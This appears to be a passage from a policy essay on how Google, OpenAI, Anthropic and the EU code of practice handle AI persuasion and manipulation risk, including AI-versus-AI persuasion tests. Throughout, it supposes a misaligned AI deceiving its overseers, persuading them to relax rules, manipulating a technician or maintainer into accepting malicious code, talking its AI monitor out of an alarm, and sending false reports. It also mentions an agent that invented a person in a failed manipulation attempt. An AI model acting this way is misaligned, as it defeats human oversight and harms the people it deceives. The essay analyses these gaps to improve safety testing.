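Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list of severe risks in September 2025. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google, 2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", where severe harm could reasonably follow. Google calls the threshold exploratory and doesn't specify how large a change counts as substantial. The AI that moved people's views on British policy by about 13 points would probably not reach it, because answering a survey about housing is not a high-stakes decision.

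Google classes manipulation as misuse, meaning a person using the model to harm others. It requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model to outsiders, but not before its own staff use the model. A model that had crossed the manipulation threshold could therefore keep advising Google's researchers without those safeguards, though they are among the most useful people for a misaligned AI to mislead.

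A separate threshold for misalignment covers part of this gap. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control. Google then reviews risky internal uses too. But it is unclear whether this threshold would cover an AI that persuaded its overseers to relax the rules.

Google recommends less protection against theft for a highly manipulative model than for one that can automate AI research, arguing that manipulation does harm more slowly and that society can defend itself. This is a mild version of premise 3, the claim that AI's social ability is too weak or people too resistant. The argument is reasonable for propaganda, which journalists and rival campaigns have months to answer, but less so for a plan that requires manipulating one technician for one afternoon.

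Google tests whether a model is near the threshold by running experiments on people. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a persuasion experiment with three groups. One group has no AI. In the other two, an AI tries to steer the participant, with explicit instructions to manipulate in one group and without them in the other. The researchers measure participants' attitudes and also give participants a chance to act on them.

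This design separates efficacy (whether the influence works) from propensity (how often the model tries to manipulate). Google needs to measure both because a model's use of manipulative tactics is a poor guide to its success, as Akbulut and colleagues found. A skilled model, for example, might rarely try to manipulate people but usually succeed when it does.

Google concluded in its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that the model had not reached the manipulation threshold, a result that is only mildly reassuring about later models.

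### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and rated each on a scale from low to critical. A model would rate critical on persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will not be much better than trained people at a similar task.

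In April 2025 the company removed the category. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way for the ability to cause severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow the ability closely.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
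- **Net new:** nobody could have done this with the tools of 2021, at least at the same scale or cost.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. It didn't assess each criterion separately. The last criterion seems the hardest to meet, because opinions usually change slowly and can change back. Election manipulation is harder to rule out on those grounds, since the winner may hold power long after voters learn that someone deceived them. The fourth criterion is easier to meet than it looks, because doing an old thing much more cheaply can count as new.

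OpenAI moved persuasion to its other rules. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists these as the Model Spec (its description of how models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These rules govern what customers do with a model and don't set a persuasion score at which OpenAI must hold a model back.

Some critics singled out this change, according to Fortune (2025). Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told the magazine that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators rather than a core risk. A stronger objection is that OpenAI didn't keep persuasion even as a "research category", its label for abilities it doesn't yet track but wants to understand better. If the problem was that nobody could confidently connect persuasion to severe harm, more research would have been a natural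 response.

The research categories still cover part of persuasion under other names. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a harmful plan such as a cyberattack without human direction, explicitly includes deceiving people when the plan requires it. Undermining safeguards also includes deception. OpenAI therefore dropped persuasion as a danger in itself but kept it as a step in a larger plan. For takeover, this is arguably the right priority, since an AI that needs one maintainer to accept malicious code does not need to sway public opinion. But a model can reach a high level of long-range autonomy through its planning or hacking skills, so testing for autonomy would not necessarily show how good the model is at deceiving people.

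### The category returns in 2026

OpenAI brought manipulation back into its risk rules in May 2026, when it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The document lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. It also sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the older framework, and counts a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage as severe.

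The new document defines three tiers of ability, with examples, for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

The argument has some force, because a laboratory test can't show whether an influence operation would get anyone's attention, and monitoring can catch a customer who runs a thousand fake accounts. But monitoring would probably do worse against an adviser who misleads a client only on the hundredth recommendation, and it can't help once someone has stolen the model and is running it on their own computers.

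### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also ties safeguards to thresholds of ability. The October 2024 revision acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but set no threshold for persuasion because Anthropic thought the ability was still too poorly understood. Google faced the same uncertainty a year later but set a threshold, which it labelled exploratory. Setting one gives Google's staff a reason to develop a test, but it also makes a commitment that nobody yet knows how to test, which Anthropic avoided.

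The policy has changed a good deal since then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, includes regular risk reports and rules for outside review of them. A report could discuss an AI's deception of Anthropic staff as a form of sabotage, without a separate threshold for persuasion. Its writers and reviewers would decide whether to cover an AI that persuades the public.

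### The European code

European rules leave companies less choice about whether to consider manipulation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies following the code must always assess their most advanced models for four risks, including harmful manipulation.

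The code, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in full in *Code of Practice*, describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting what people believe or do, aimed either at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The second group matters for AI takeover because it would include the executives and officials who decide whether to keep using a model that behaves suspiciously. The code also defines deception by its results, much as Park and colleagues do, so a regulator need not prove intent.

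Under the code, companies should define measurable tiers for each of the four risks, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's short passage on manipulation seems inconsistent with this because it contains no measurable tier.

The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the type of harm. A company has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or property, or for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A failed attempt, such as the one by the agent that invented Lena Brandt, would probably count only as a near miss. Under the code, a report on a serious incident should include patterns of near misses, so a company might not have to report a near miss if no serious incident has occurred.

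In its *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), the European Partnership for Democracy welcomes the code's mention of democratic processes but objects that the code covers them only under harmful manipulation, and asks for more detail on elections and civic participation. The request for detail is fair, since a company could satisfy a loosely worded duty with a weak test.

The AI Act also bans some manipulation outright. The European Commission's *Recital 29* describes techniques that people can't perceive or can't resist, and that distort their behavior in a significantly harmful way. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even without intent to manipulate, but only if several demanding conditions are all met, some of them highly subjective. A chatbot that shifted opinions by a few points would be very unlikely to meet them.

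### When the listener is another AI

A company that sets a threshold has to test whether its models reach it, and experiments on thousands of people are slow and expensive. One shortcut is to have the model persuade another AI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on ten recent models at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each model tried to reverse the opinion of an AI playing a voter. Success rates ranged from 82.2% for ByteDance's Doubao to 98.8% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

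No person changed their mind in this test, so these figures don't show superhuman persuasion. The bar for success was also low, because any movement in the intended direction counted. If a listener's answers changed at random, going up 40% of the time, down 40% of the time and staying the same otherwise, a persuader with no effect would have a 40% success rate.

The success rate also counts every movement equally, regardless of size. Doubao had the lowest success rate, but it moved the listener by 3.64 points on average. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max succeeded 95.5% of the time but moved the listener by only 3.25 points. In a second test, which measured whether the models could change how the AI voted, Doubao came first with 94.4% and Claude fell to 77.4%. A company deciding which model to worry about would therefore reach a different conclusion depending on the measure it used.

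The best reason for caution comes from the same researchers, who used 9,566 records of human behavior to retrain two smaller AI models as listeners that resist persuasion the way people with various personalities do. Against the same eight persuaders, the average shift fell from 3.56 points to 1.34 for one listener and from 3.29 to 1.68 for the other. About half or more of the effect measured before retraining therefore came from the listeners being too easy to persuade.

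Liu and colleagues blame the way companies train AI models, which rewards the models for being agreeable and helpful. An agreeable AI lacks people's reasons to resist a request, such as boredom, distrust of strangers and fear of losing their jobs. A simulated technician who agrees to run an illegal batch has no job to lose and can't mention the odd request to a colleague.

Even after retraining, simulated listeners may respond differently from people, resisting too much or resisting the wrong things. Testing the same persuaders on both people and simulated listeners would show whether the simulation predicts which persuaders do best and how much they sway people. The EU code similarly requires evidence that a test's results are a fair guide to behavior outside the test.

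Simulated listeners can still show whether a model is willing to argue for a harmful position, and they let a developer compare two versions of a model cheaply before paying for an experiment on people. An earlier test by the Shanghai laboratory, with human participants and nine controversial topics, also found that more capable models were more persuasive, so the simulation may get some broad trends right. A model's ability to persuade other AIs also matters where one AI checks another's work, because a model that can talk its AI monitor out of raising an alarm may never have to persuade a person.

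### What each rule would catch

A persuasive model, a failed attempt at manipulation and a successful one would set off different rules.

| Rule | A model that greatly shifts average opinion | An attempt to manipulate that fails | Manipulation that does serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's framework | Only if the stakes are high and severe harm could follow | Tests record attempts, but the threshold depends on ability | Can prompt a new assessment |
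| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | Partly, through research on deception and autonomy | Left mainly to product rules and misuse investigations |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | No defined level | Perhaps, through monitoring | Yes, through monitoring and incident response |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if the company defines a suitable tier | Mostly as a near miss | Yes, with deadlines for reporting some harms |
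| AI Act ban | No | Probably not | Yes, if it meets all the conditions |

Rules that apply only after harm appears are suited to dangers that build up slowly. If a biased chatbot starts to affect an election, investigators may have time to notice and the company can change the model. European officials have moved partly toward this approach. At a July 2026 meeting with the code's signatories, they discussed supplementing pre-release tests with information from real use, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

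A takeover leaves no time to learn from the first case, so the rules that matter most for it are those that apply before release or inside the company, and these are also the least developed. Testing average persuasion or counting manipulative attempts could miss a model that is ordinary in debate but very good at finding the one engineer who will help, or an AI adviser that has been honest so far. The EU code does name high-stakes decision-makers as possible targets, but a test on a few thousand paid volunteers would include hardly any of them. A more relevant test would give an AI's overseers a false report from the AI, with their usual time and tools to check it, and measure how often they found the error.
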